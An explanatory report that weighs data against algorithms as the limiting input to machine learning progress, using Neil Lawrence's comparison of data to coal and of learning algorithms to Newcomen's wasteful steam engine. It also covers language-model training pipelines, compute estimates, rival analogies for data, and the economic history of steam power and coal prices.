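# Data or algorithms: which is the scarcer input to AI progress, and what the steam engine and coal can teach about it

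## How machine learning uses data, algorithms and compute

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models built this way. Building one takes data (the text, recordings, demonstrations and practice tasks from which the model learns), an algorithm (the design of the model and its training procedure) and compute (the calculation that training requires). Developers spend heavily on all three, and people in the field disagree about which is hardest to get more of. In 2015 and 2016 the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence took a side by comparing data to coal and learning algorithms to an early, very wasteful steam engine.

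Lawrence's own summary of the field, in *What is Machine Learning?*, fits on one line:

$$\text{data} + \text{model} \xrightarrow{\text{compute}} \text{prediction}$$

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Choosing the kind of function builds in some assumptions about the world, and the data then determine the parameters' values. In *Data Science and Digital Systems*, Lawrence uses "algorithm" only for the way of combining the model with the data. In most of the debate about AI progress, and in this report, the word covers both the model's design and the procedure that trains it.

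### A model with two adjustable numbers

The smallest useful example is a straight line. In *Week 1* of a course on the foundations of machine learning, Lawrence fits the line $f(x) = mx + c$ to four points. The model has two parameters, the slope $m$ and the intercept $c$. Lawrence generates the points from a line with $m = 1.4$ and $c = -3.1$, adds random noise, and then checks whether the training procedure recovers those values from a deliberately bad initial guess, $m = 0$ and $c = -5$.

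A single point without noise shows how this works. At $x = 1$ the true line has the value $-1.7$. The starting guess predicts $-5$, which is 3.3 too low, so the squared error is 10.89. Calculus gives the direction in which to move each parameter so that the error falls fastest, and the procedure takes a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.01, the value in Lawrence's notes, each parameter rises by $2 \times 0.01 \times 3.3 = 0.066$. The prediction is now $-4.868$ and the squared error about 10.04. Each repetition closes 4% of the remaining gap between the prediction and the true value, and after a hundred repetitions the gap is about 0.06. This loop of predicting, measuring the error and adjusting is called gradient descent, and the largest language models train by a version of it.

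The example also shows where the loop stops being useful. Trained on that single point, the model settles at $m = 1.65$ and $c = -3.35$. This line passes exactly through the point but is still wrong, since at $x = 3$ it gives 1.6 and the true value is 1.1. More compute will not help, because the error on the available data is already zero. More data would help, in the form of a second point at a different $x$. A better algorithm that needs less data would help just as much. For example, if the designer knew in advance that the slope was 1.4 and fixed it there, one point would be enough to find the intercept.

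The same trade-off exists in real systems. A cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a picture, and the designers of convolutional neural networks, a type of model for images, built that fact into the function. A model without it has to learn the fact from examples, and *What is Machine Learning?* points out that this takes a lot more data for the same performance. A learner's data efficiency is how little data it needs to reach a given level of performance.

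### The three inputs in a present-day language model

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it predicts each token from the ones before it. The preceding text is $x$ and the next token is $y$, so one document supplies thousands of examples and nobody has to label them by hand.

Most leading companies disclose little about how they do this. One of the fullest recent accounts is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six models and releases the data and code behind them. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters, compared with two for Lawrence's line.

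Its data come from large crawls of the web, along with Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites, scientific papers, patents and court opinions. Software removes duplicates and personal information, and automatic classifiers then grade the remaining text for quality. The top two quality tiers hold about 1.9 trillion of the 6.75 trillion tokens of web text that the team graded, a little over a quarter. The amount of text a developer would choose to train on is therefore much smaller than the amount on the web.

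The team also makes data. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that a model or a program produced them. Other language models wrote much of this data, including worked solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems and 259 million programming tasks. The team also added questions about the text of many web pages, such as how often the letter "g" occurs on a page, and used a short program instead of a language model to compute the answers.

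On the algorithm side, the model is a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, which uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the relevant parts of the preceding text. It is also a "mixture of experts", meaning that in most layers it selects eight of 192 small sub-networks to process each token, along with one that all tokens share. As a result, each token uses only about 23.6 billion of the parameters. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments, is AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent. It made 450,000 adjustments, each based on about 34 million tokens.

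The team also had to choose a training recipe, which sets how large the steps should be, how many tokens to process before each one, what mixture of text to use and when to change it. They settled much of this by training small trial models first, but still had to rewind the full run to an earlier saved state 40 times, usually because the error had suddenly jumped. Much of what is called "algorithm" is practical knowledge of this sort, which doesn't fit easily in an equation.

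The compute came from Nvidia H200 chips, eight to a server. The usual unit for the work such chips do is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets out the standard estimate for a training run:

$$C \approx 6NT$$

Training a model takes about $6NT$ operations (FLOP), where $N$ is the number of parameters active on each token and $T$ is the number of tokens. For each token, the model uses roughly two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model, with 23.6 billion active parameters and 15.1 trillion tokens, took about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, more than two hundred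 times as much.

Under the formula, a developer who doubles the amount of good training text must either double the compute or train a smaller model.

### Stages of training, and the data each one uses

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage, and in K2-Horizon it takes most of the compute. The model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus, which gives it most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The K2 Team then trains the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of models carrying out tasks step by step.

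Post-training, the stage after pretraining, uses other kinds of data. Demonstrations are examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as a request with a good answer or a whole job done from start to finish. People write some of them and stronger models write others. As in pretraining, the model learns by imitation, here by predicting the tokens of the demonstration. The K2-Horizon flagship used about 330 billion tokens at this stage, a small fraction of its pretraining corpus.

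A reinforcement learning environment is a constructed task with an automatic or expert-made score, such as a programming job with tests that the code must pass or a simulated customer with a problem to solve. The model makes several attempts, a checking program or a judge scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. The developer supplies the task and the means of scoring, and the model trains on text it generates itself instead of imitating examples.

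Generating that text uses compute before the model has learned anything from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts three passes in its reinforcement learning method, one through the model to generate the attempts, one through a reference copy for comparison, and then the training pass. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of energy use in building language models, found that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip-hours in the pipeline it measured, or 17% of the total, excluding compute spent separately on generating data. The study predicts that this share will rise, because models that reason at length write longer attempts.

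The order of these stages varies. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each field, first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. It then trains a single model to match the specialists. The K2 Team trains its flagship's specialists with reinforcement learning first, merges them, and then uses demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps.

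The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes post-training as moderately demanding in compute and highly demanding in labour, though synthetic data is reducing the labour. It also finds that improvements in capability come increasingly from this stage and from extra compute at the time of use. A developer with trillions of tokens of web text may therefore still be short of another kind of data, well-made tasks with trustworthy scores.

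### One scale for improvements, and how fast the inputs grow

Better algorithms and better data have no natural unit in common, so researchers usually measure both by the compute they save. The compute-efficiency gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance:

- The old method reaches a certain test score with $10^{24}$ FLOP.
- The new method reaches the same score with $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so the gain is $10^{24} / (2.5 \times 10^{23}) = 4$.

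A developer can also keep training compute at $10^{24}$ FLOP and get a model that would have needed $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP with the old method.

*K2-Horizon* provides a fairly clean example of an algorithmic gain, because it compares two mid-sized models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. One is a conventional "dense" model that uses all of its 32 billion parameters on every token, and the other is a sparse model that uses about 4.7 billion of its parameters on each token. By the $6NT$ estimate, the sparse model needed a seventh of the compute. At the end of pretraining, it trailed the dense model by between 1.2 and 3.7 points on four standard tests, so the gain in compute efficiency from the sparse design is somewhat less than sevenfold.

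Developers usually change the algorithms and the data together. A new model tends to have a new architecture, a cleaner corpus and more synthetic text, and an outsider sees only that less compute is now needed to reach the same score. These combined gains are called software progress. Many writers call them "algorithmic progress" instead, but a post in Epoch AI's newsletter says this is probably a misnomer, because much of the saving may come from better data. The post's best guess is that software progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. It adds that the guess might be different on another day.

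According to figures collected by Bengio and colleagues, the compute behind the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5 times a year, training datasets about 2.5 times a year, and algorithmic efficiency, on a 2024 estimate, between 2 and 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, also reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chips deliver only about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so developers have had to spend more to sustain that growth, and the cost of training has risen about 3.5 times a year.

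The slower growth of datasets doesn't show that data is the scarcer input. Since $C \approx 6NT$, a fivefold rise in compute with a 2.5-fold rise in tokens leaves room for models to double in active size. Datasets may therefore have grown more slowly partly because developers chose to use some of the new compute for larger models. The dataset figure also counts tokens regardless of quality, while the efficiency figure is measured in compute and may include the benefit of better data. Neither figure measures how much better a model would have been with more of one input and the same amount of the others, which is closer to what people mean by scarcity.

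Compute has a price and a known rate of growth. A model also needs data and algorithms, and it is harder to tell which of these two is holding progress back.

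## The claim that data is to machine learning what coal was to the steam engine

When OpenAI launched as a non-profit in December 2015, it planned to publish its code and papers so that everyone could benefit from AI. Neil Lawrence, then a professor of machine learning at the University of Sheffield, welcomed the plan in a Guardian column, *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015), but doubted that it would be enough. He wrote that machine learning is a little like baking. The programmer supplies a recipe, but somebody still has to provide the eggs, the flour and the oven, which stand for data and large computing facilities. Google and Facebook had already given recipes away, and Lawrence thought they could do this because their real value lay in the data they held about people.

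Lawrence changed the comparison in March 2016, in a blog post called *Deep Learning, Pachinko, and James Watt*. Thomas Newcomen invented a steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. It sprayed cold water into a cylinder full of steam. Each stroke therefore cooled the metal, and the next charge of steam had to reheat it. By Lawrence's account, this wasted so much coal that the engine had little effect on the tin mines near Newcomen's home in south-west England. Coalfields used it widely because they had fuel on site. James Watt later added a separate condenser, a second vessel where the steam could cool while the cylinder stayed hot. Lawrence credits the condenser with doubling the engine's efficiency and making it practical for Cornish tin mines and for railways.

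| Steam | Machine learning | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine | The deep learning algorithms of 2016 | Both work, but use far more of their main input than they should need |
| Coal | Data | The input that the machine consumes in bulk |
| Coalfield | The major internet companies | The input is plentiful where the machine stands |
| Tin mine | Medicine, above all rare and complex diseases | There is a need for the machine but too little to feed it |
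| Separate condenser | A much more data-efficient way of learning | More work from the same input |

### The argument in four premises

Lawrence did not number his steps, but the argument comes apart into four claims:

1. Recent successes in AI owe far more to the growth of data than to better algorithms.
2. Current algorithms waste data, as Newcomen's engine wasted coal.
3. They therefore pay where data is abundant, at the large internet companies, and not in fields such as rare diseases.
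4. A gain in data efficiency like the one Watt's condenser brought in fuel would spread the benefit to those fields.

Lawrence supports the claim about past success with a thought experiment. He argues that researchers would have failed if they had applied the methods of 2016 to the data they had when they first attempted object recognition or translation. This is probably right, but it shows only that the new data was necessary. Old algorithms trained on the new data might have failed too, and evidence that they would have would refute the premise. Researchers could look for that evidence by training old and new algorithms on both old and new data, with the same compute each time.

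Compute complicates the claim further. The blog post sets data against algorithms, but Lawrence's abstract for *The Data Delusion*, a talk at the 2016 Deep Learning Summit in London, credits data and compute together. According to the abstract, the underlying technology changed little in the twenty years between a computer beating Garry Kasparov at chess and AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol at Go. AlphaGo fits the abstract's account better than the blog post's. It learned partly from records of professional games, but also from a great many games against itself. A developer with the rules of Go and enough chips could produce such games without owning any existing data.

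The evidence that algorithms waste data comes from comparing them with people. Vision systems train on far more labelled images than a person needs to recognise an object, and translation systems on more text than anyone could read. Lawrence had made the same complaint in January 2016 in *Google AI versus the Go grandmaster*. That June, the International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML (2016), hosted a workshop on data-efficient learning, whose organisers listed personalised healthcare and robotics among the fields where existing methods struggled. The gap has lasted, and Forethought expects in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* that even an AI able to match people at AI research will at first learn less than they do from the same number of examples.

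But a person who recognises a new animal after one picture has already spent years looking at things, with a brain that evolution shaped for it. Some of the machine's extra data may only make up for that head start. Calling the extra data "waste" also implies that a better method could manage with less. That premise would be false if no learner starting from the same knowledge could do much better on the same data. The data would then be like the energy needed to lift the water, which no improvement to the engine can reduce.

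One kind of evidence that could refute the claim about who benefits is a developer that reaches the front of the field without a large private store of data. OpenAI comes close. In 2015 Lawrence asked how OpenAI would get enough data, since it had no search engine or social network. OpenAI still launched ChatGPT in 2022, after training on text that was mostly open to anyone on the web. Holders of private data may have gained in other ways, but they did not keep newcomers out.

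The other is success in a field with little data of its own, but the evidence on this is harder to interpret. *Accelerating AI for science* (Lawrence and Montgomery, 2024) still pairs coal and heat engines with data and "data engines", but it gives a broader explanation for AI's uneven spread through the sciences. AI played little if any role in Britain's response to COVID-19, and the paper's reasons include poor data quality, flawed methods and poor reporting. It adds that the obstacle for many scientists is that existing tools are too hard to use. A more data-efficient algorithm would not fix badly recorded data or teach scientists to program.

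An algorithmic equivalent of Watt's condenser would help some fields more than others, depending on how far each falls short of the data it needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm needs a million patient records to make useful diagnoses. Doubling its data efficiency, to match the gain Lawrence attributes to Watt, would cut that to 500,000. That would be enough for a condition with 600,000 records, but a rare disease with 600 would need a total gain of about 1,700-fold, or nearly eleven doublings. Rare diseases are also worse off than the tin mines were, because a mine owner could pay to ship in coal, but a hospital can't increase the number of people who have a rare disease.

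The premise about spreading the benefit would fail if the companies with the most data captured nearly all of a large gain, which could happen because they would use the better algorithm too. The premise would also matter much less if the benefit spread without such a gain, and Lawrence's recent policy writing leans this way. *AI Policy's Missing Half* (2026) argues that recent progress has come from combining and directing existing models, which people can now do in ordinary language. Lawrence therefore expects the cost and skill needed to adopt AI to drop sharply. His example is South Cambridgeshire District Council, whose planning officers design and maintain their own tools with help from university researchers. In his slides for *Time to Reset* (2026), he says the value lies in millions of firms and workers building on the models. This goal is close to the 2016 one, but it no longer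 depends on a new learning algorithm.

### Lawrence's remedy: average over many possible models

The blog post also proposes a way to build the condenser and explains it with Pachinko, a Japanese game in which a ball drops through rows of pins. Lawrence compares a deep network to a Pachinko machine. An image goes in at the top as a ball, each row of pins deflects it, and where it comes out is the answer. The positions of the pins are the model's parameters. DeepFace, a face recognition system built at Facebook, had more than 120 million parameters.

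Ordinary training is gradient descent, which nudges all the pins a little after each drop and ends with one fixed setting. This works well after a huge number of drops, but a slight change at the top can send the ball somewhere different. After only a few drops, many settings of the pins fit everything seen so far but predict different paths for the next ball, and ordinary training keeps only one of them.

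The straight line from the previous section is a small example of the problem. After training on a single point ($x = 1$, $y = -1.7$), it predicted 1.6 at $x = 3$, where the true value is 1.1. But every line through that point fits equally well, and a line with slope $m$ predicts $2m - 1.7$ at $x = 3$. If any slope from 0 to 3 is equally plausible, the predictions range from $-1.7$ to $4.3$, with an average of 1.3. The average is close to the true value partly because the assumed range of slopes was sensible. The more dependable gain is the width of the range, which shows that the prediction at $x = 3$ is very uncertain, while at $x = 1$ every line gives the same value.

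Lawrence wants to do this for a whole deep network. If $\theta$ stands for one setting of all the parameters and $D$ for the data, the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The method averages the predictions from every possible setting, weighting each by how plausible the data make that setting. Lawrence would also let the ball's path vary, so that each row of pins gives a spread of positions and uncertainty carries through the whole model. With plenty of data, the plausible settings narrow towards one and the method becomes ordinary deep learning, so its benefit comes when data is scarce. In the line example, a second noise-free point would have this effect, because only one line passes through both points.

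The integral is hard to compute because it covers every possible setting of the model's parameters. Even if each of DeepFace's 120 million parameters had only two possible values, there would be $2^{120{,}000{,}000}$ settings to consider, a number with about 36 million digits. Mathematicians can solve the integral exactly for a single layer that is a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions), but not for a stack of such layers.

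Lawrence's answer is the variational method, which replaces the impossible sum with a search. The designer chooses a simple family of probability distributions over the settings, such as bell curves with adjustable centres and widths. The computer looks for the member of that family closest to the true distribution. It scores each candidate by how well its settings fit the data and the starting assumptions on average, plus the candidate's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. The search can again use gradient descent. The result is approximate, but Lawrence expected it to often beat a single fixed choice of settings when data is scarce.

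The entropy term connects Lawrence's argument to the steam engine. Watt's engine saved fuel because its cylinder stayed hot, and Lawrence wants to keep the model "hot" too, meaning as uncertain as the data allow. The comparison has a mathematical basis, because entropy and variational methods both belong to the physics of heat, but that doesn't guarantee a data saving of any particular size. In the abstract for *Data Efficiency and Machine Learning*, a May 2016 talk, Lawrence said only that entropy "may provide the key".

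Averaging over many settings of the parameters takes more calculation than finding one, so this remedy reduces the need for data partly by using more compute. The developers of the largest language models mostly still train a single setting, though they may have achieved a comparable saving in data by other means.

### Data as oil, and data as sand

A better-known comparison is that data is the new oil. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the British mathematician Clive Humby coined it in 2006 to make the point that raw data, like crude oil, is worthless until somebody refines it. The comparison became common in boardrooms and legislatures after *The Economist* put it on a cover in May 2017. It draws attention to whoever owns the wells and refineries, while Lawrence's coal comparison draws attention to the engine and suggests responding to a shortage by making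 the engine burn less.

Comparing data to oil or coal is misleading because any number of models can train on the same text, while two engines cannot burn the same fuel. Economists call data a nonrival good for this reason. *Data for Inclusion* (2025) cites a formal result by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that nonrivalry brings increasing returns when firms may reuse each other's data, so a firm that hoards data out of fear of its competitors makes the economy worse off. This matters a good deal for Lawrence's argument, because a company could share its data with every hospital and still have all of it, whereas a coalfield that supplied every tin mine would have less coal for itself. Sharing is therefore a second way to help those in the tin mines' position, and Lawrence recommended it in 2015, before he took up the coal comparison.

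Unlike oil, data also loses value as it ages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports an estimate that the text used to train language models has an effective half-life of about seven years. At that rate, text loses three quarters of its value in fourteen years, so a stockpile needs a constant supply of new text.

The publisher Tim O'Reilly has suggested that data is more like sand than oil. According to ITWeb Brainstorm (2022), the analyst Benedict Evans adopted the comparison in the Financial Times, arguing that data is valuable only in bulk and that data collected for one purpose is often useless for another. If so, a country or company can't simply stockpile "data" in general. This also weakens the comparison with coal, since one ton of coal can be used in much the same way as another.

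In *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?* (2024), the historian Niall Ferguson and John-Clark Levin argue that the industry is running out only of data that is easy to obtain. They were answering sceptics who expected AI to stall once models had trained on most of the internet. They compare data to oil, whose deposits differ greatly in how hard they are to extract. While oil was cheap, before the embargo of 1973, only the easy deposits were worth exploiting. Higher prices then made deep drilling and shale profitable, and forecasts of "peak oil" failed one after another. Ferguson and Levin expect the same of data. They cite estimates that search engines cannot reach between 96% and 99.8% of online data, and that about 90% of the holdings of the Smithsonian and the UK National Archives are still undigitised. Things nobody records at present, such as the hand movements of surgeons, may be a larger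 source still.

The mechanism is sound, because a higher price does make costlier sources worth using, but the quantities are less persuasive. Oil from shale does the same work as oil from an easy well, but most of what search engines can't reach is not a substitute for good text. It includes private cloud storage and password-protected databases. Even on the open web, the K2 Team found that only a minority of the text was graded as high quality. Privacy law also forbids the use of some data at any price. And if developers must pay more and more for each useful example, then data has become scarcer in the economic sense, even though it has not run out. Ferguson and Levin allow for another solution, closer to Lawrence's, in which synthetic data and better reasoning let models learn from far less data.

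### Rahimi, LeCun and the engine that came before its theory

The steam engine came up again in December 2017, in an argument about theory. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht had won an award for a ten-year-old paper at NIPS, the main machine learning conference. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy", with researchers relying on tricks that worked but that few of them understood (Synced, 2017).

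Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Ali Rahimi's criticism of machine learning's lack of theory insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before optics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He compared the criticism to blaming Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz, the physicists who later helped to explain heat and energy. He also thought the same attitude had led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, in favour of methods about which they could prove theorems.

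In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and said that more mathematics for its own sake would not help, but he still wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that newcomers could learn what the experts knew by intuition. Rahimi and Recht's *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) added that by rigour they meant mainly better experiments, controlled like those physicists run. The two sides were therefore closer than the word "alchemy" suggested. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) also pointed out that real alchemists made many useful discoveries.

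Lawrence agrees that thermodynamics took a long time to catch up with Watt, yet his own programme starts with the theory of entropy and uses it to seek a more efficient learner. If LeCun is right that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, machine learning's equivalent of Watt's condenser is more likely to come from tinkering. VentureBeat quotes a critic of the comparison who objects that engineering like the steam engine's historically rested on natural science, whereas deep learning grew out of a metaphor about the brain.

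The addendum raises a more practical problem for anyone trying to build the equivalent of the condenser, a training method that needs less data. Practitioners adjust their models until gradient descent can train them, so the models in use are those that suit gradient descent. A faster optimiser can then do worse on new data, even when it is better in principle. A data-efficient training method would face the same problem if researchers tested it on these models, and it might need new models designed for it.

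### What a comparison with steam can establish

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* says that arguments from analogy vary widely in strength. At the strong end, engineers can predict stresses in a solid structure from water flowing through pipes, because the same equations govern both. At the weak end, an analogy shows only that an idea is worth testing. Charles Darwin claimed about this much for his comparison of natural selection to the breeding of domestic animals. In a letter quoted in the entry, he said the comparison made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", and that the next step was to see how many facts the hypothesis explained.

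The philosopher Paul Bartha's dissertation, *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences*, starts from a test for analogies that the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed. The features that the two cases are known to share must be causally related, in the familiar case, to the feature that the argument predicts in the new one. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation holds in the new case. Lawrence's argument meets the first condition, because fuel was the obstacle at the tin mines and an engine that burned less could therefore work there. The same relation holds in medicine if a shortage of data is the main obstacle, but it is much weaker if the obstacle is bad records or a lack of trained staff. Researchers can find out which obstacle is the main one for each disease.

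Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, separates analogies that predict from analogies that supply concepts. Lawrence's comparison is most useful for supplying concepts. It treats data efficiency as a property of an algorithm that researchers can measure and improve, and explains why a small gain might matter little at Google but a great deal in a clinic. Ferguson and Levin use their comparison to predict, which is harder, because a run of failed forecasts about oil is at best indirect evidence about text. The steam comparison can't supply a forecast either. Watt found a large saving in Newcomen's engine, but this doesn't show that a similar saving is possible in today's algorithms, or how long it would take to find.

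## What the history of steam and coal shows

Watt's condenser was one step in almost two hundred years of improvements to the steam engine. The starting point was an engine so wasteful that few people outside the coalfields could afford to run it.

### Newcomen's engine and Watt's condenser

Thomas Newcomen was an ironmonger whose firm made machinery for mines. Mine shafts went below the water table and filled with water, and one colliery in Warwickshire used 500 horses to lift it out, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine*. Newcomen's engine did this work with a heavy beam that rocked like a seesaw. A pump hung from one end, and a piston in an open-topped cylinder hung from the other. Each stroke had three steps:

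1. The pump end was heavier, so it sank and pulled the piston up. Steam from the boiler filled the cylinder below the piston.
2. A valve shut off the steam, and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder. The steam condensed to a little water and left a partial vacuum.
3. The air above pushed the piston down into the vacuum. The pump end rose and lifted water out of the mine.

The atmosphere, not the steam, pushed the piston, with a force of 14.7 pounds on every square inch. William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) mentions an engine at Herland mine in Cornwall with a cylinder 70 inches across. With a perfect vacuum in a cylinder that size, the atmosphere would push the piston with a force of about 25 tons.

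The cold jet also wasted the coal, because on every stroke much of the fresh steam condensed on the chilled metal and lifted no water.

James Watt noticed the problem while working on a model of a Newcomen engine for the University of Glasgow, and he patented the separate condenser in 1769. When steam had filled the cylinder, a valve opened into the condenser, which was kept cold and at low pressure. The steam rushed in and condensed, so the pressure under the piston fell as before without cold water touching the cylinder. Watt also closed the top of the cylinder so that steam rather than cold air pushed the piston down.

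### How much coal the engines burned

Engineers judged an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could lift by one foot on a bushel of coal. Historians usually turn this round and give the coal burned per horsepower-hour. One horsepower-hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds of work, so with a bushel of 84 pounds the conversion is

$$\text{pounds of coal per horsepower-hour} = \frac{84 \times 1{,}980{,}000}{\text{duty}}$$

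In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton calculated the duty of fifteen Newcomen engines at Newcastle, meaning the work each did per bushel of coal. The average was 5.59 million foot-pounds, which comes to about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour.

This agrees with the figures in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), which fall from about 30 pounds before Watt to 12.5 with Watt's engine, 5 with high-pressure steam in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 with very high pressure in the early twentieth. The paper has "per year", which must be an error for "per hour".

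In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, Allen (2010) estimates that a Newcomen engine of 1727 burned 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Owners and operators then made many small improvements, and Smeaton built a small engine on which he varied one component at a time to find the best proportions. His full-size engine of 1772 burned 17.6 pounds. Engineers had cut fuel use by a factor of 2.5 without changing Newcomen's basic design. Watt's engine improved on the typical Newcomen engine by about the same factor.

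The size of Watt's saving depends on the engine chosen for comparison. Smeaton found that a Watt engine burned 8.8 pounds of coal, half as much as Smeaton's best Newcomen engine, so Lawrence's statement that the condenser doubled efficiency is right for that comparison. According to Pole's treatise, Watt's engine did nearly three times as much work per unit of coal as the average engine. Cornish Mining's *Engines and Steam Technologies* gives a saving of around 75%, which would be a fourfold gain in efficiency. Claims about the efficiency of a new learning algorithm need the same care, since a poorly tuned baseline makes any new one look good.

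### How far from the pit each engine could go

The fuel for one horsepower-hour costs $c \times p$, where $c$ is the coal the engine burns and $p$ is the price of coal. Suppose a Newcomen engine that burns 30 pounds just pays at the pithead, where coal costs $p_0$. A better engine has the same fuel cost when

$$p = p_0 \times \frac{30}{c}$$

With Crafts's figures, and a pithead price of 5 shillings a ton, the result is:

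| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour | Price it can pay, as a multiple of the pithead price | Price per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen | 30 lb | 1 | 5 shillings |
| Watt | 12.5 lb | 2.4 | 12 shillings |
| High pressure, mid-nineteenth century | 5 lb | 6 | 30 shillings |
| Very high pressure, early twentieth century | 2 lb | 15 | 75 shillings |

Five shillings is close to the actual price at Newcastle. *The Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842* (Allen, 2023) gives coal prices from across England for three dates. In 1842 a ton cost 4 shillings in Lancashire, 5 or 6 around Newcastle, 9 in Coventry and 12 in Coalbrookdale. It cost 22 in Norwich, 24 in Chichester on the south coast and 37 in Dunstable, north-west of London. By this calculation, Watt's engine was economical away from the pithead, but only within the coalfields. A high-pressure engine was economical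 in Norwich and Chichester, and only the last generation of engines was economical in Dunstable.

Cheaper transport also helped. In 1695 coal in Chichester cost 50 shillings, ten times the Newcastle price, which would have been too much even for a high-pressure engine. By 1842 it cost less than five times the Newcastle price. The engine could be used on the south coast partly because it burned less coal and partly because shipping coal there had become cheaper. For machine learning, the equivalent of cheaper shipping is easier access to existing data.

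The sum is only a rough guide. It leaves out the cost of the engine, so the full cost of steam power fell more slowly than the fuel bill. Crafts puts the annual cost of one horsepower at £33.5 in 1760 and £20.4 in 1800, a fall by a factor of 1.6, compared with 2.4 for fuel alone. Allen's prices are also mostly for household coal, while an engine at a coal mine could burn waste. The engineer John Desaguliers wrote in 1744 that collieries ran their engines on coal they could not have sold, so their fuel was nearly free.

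Equal fuel cost also did not determine whether an engine was profitable. A mine with rich ore and no river to turn a water wheel could pay far more for power than a colliery could. Cornwall had several such mines.

### Why Britain built the wasteful version

The economic historian Robert Allen uses prices to explain why the steam engine appeared in Britain. The science behind it came from all over Europe. The Italian Evangelista Torricelli had weighed the atmosphere with a barometer, the German Otto von Guericke had used air pressure to lift weights in 1672, and the Frenchman Denis Papin had made a vacuum by condensing steam in 1675. But turning Papin's experiment into a working engine took years of expensive development, which Allen argues was worth paying for only in Britain.

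In the first of the argument's two stages, someone invents a machine that saves one input by using much more of another. Allen (2009), in *The steam engine*, calls Newcomen's engine a "biased" technical change of this kind because it greatly raised the demand for fuel. Such a machine barely covers its costs even in the best place for it. Eighteenth-century Britain suited Newcomen's engine because wages were among the highest in the world, coal at Newcastle was very cheap, and the mining industry, the largest in Europe, provided customers. In Beijing or Paris, where energy cost far more, the engine would have lost money.

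In the second stage, the people who build and run the machine improve it to use less of every input, including the cheap one, because any saving lowers costs. Eventually the machine becomes profitable in places where the first version could not be. Allen puts this point for the steam engine at about 3 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, which the best Cornish engines reached by 1847, and says the price of coal then became irrelevant.

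The price of coal still mattered, so "irrelevant" is too strong, but it no longer ruled out steam power in most of the country. An engine that burns 3 pounds of coal per horsepower each hour uses about four tons per horsepower in a 3,000-hour year. At 1842 prices, those four tons would have cost £1 in Newcastle and more than £7 in Dunstable. The total annual cost of a horsepower in a Manchester mill was then around £13.

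Allen finds the same pattern in other industries. English pottery kilns were cheap to build and let much of their heat escape through a hole in the top. Chinese potters, who paid more for fuel, passed the hot air through a series of chambers. Both designs made sense at local prices, and an engineer who looked only at the English kiln would have underestimated how much fuel a kiln could save.

The best-known objection is that prices cannot produce inventions. In *The Enlightened Economy* (2009), the economic historian Joel Mokyr instead credits an "Industrial Enlightenment", in which people came to believe that they could improve production by studying nature and sharing what they learned. The history of steam gives this view some support. Newcomen's engine depended on recent discoveries about the atmosphere, and Smeaton improved it with careful experiments. Allen accepts that the science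 was necessary. He attributes the lack of an industrial revolution in the late Middle Ages, when wages were also high, partly to lower literacy and the absence of that science. But the science was available in France and Italy too, and it doesn't explain why the engines went to British coalfields. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since knowledge could make the engine possible while prices determined where people would pay to develop it.

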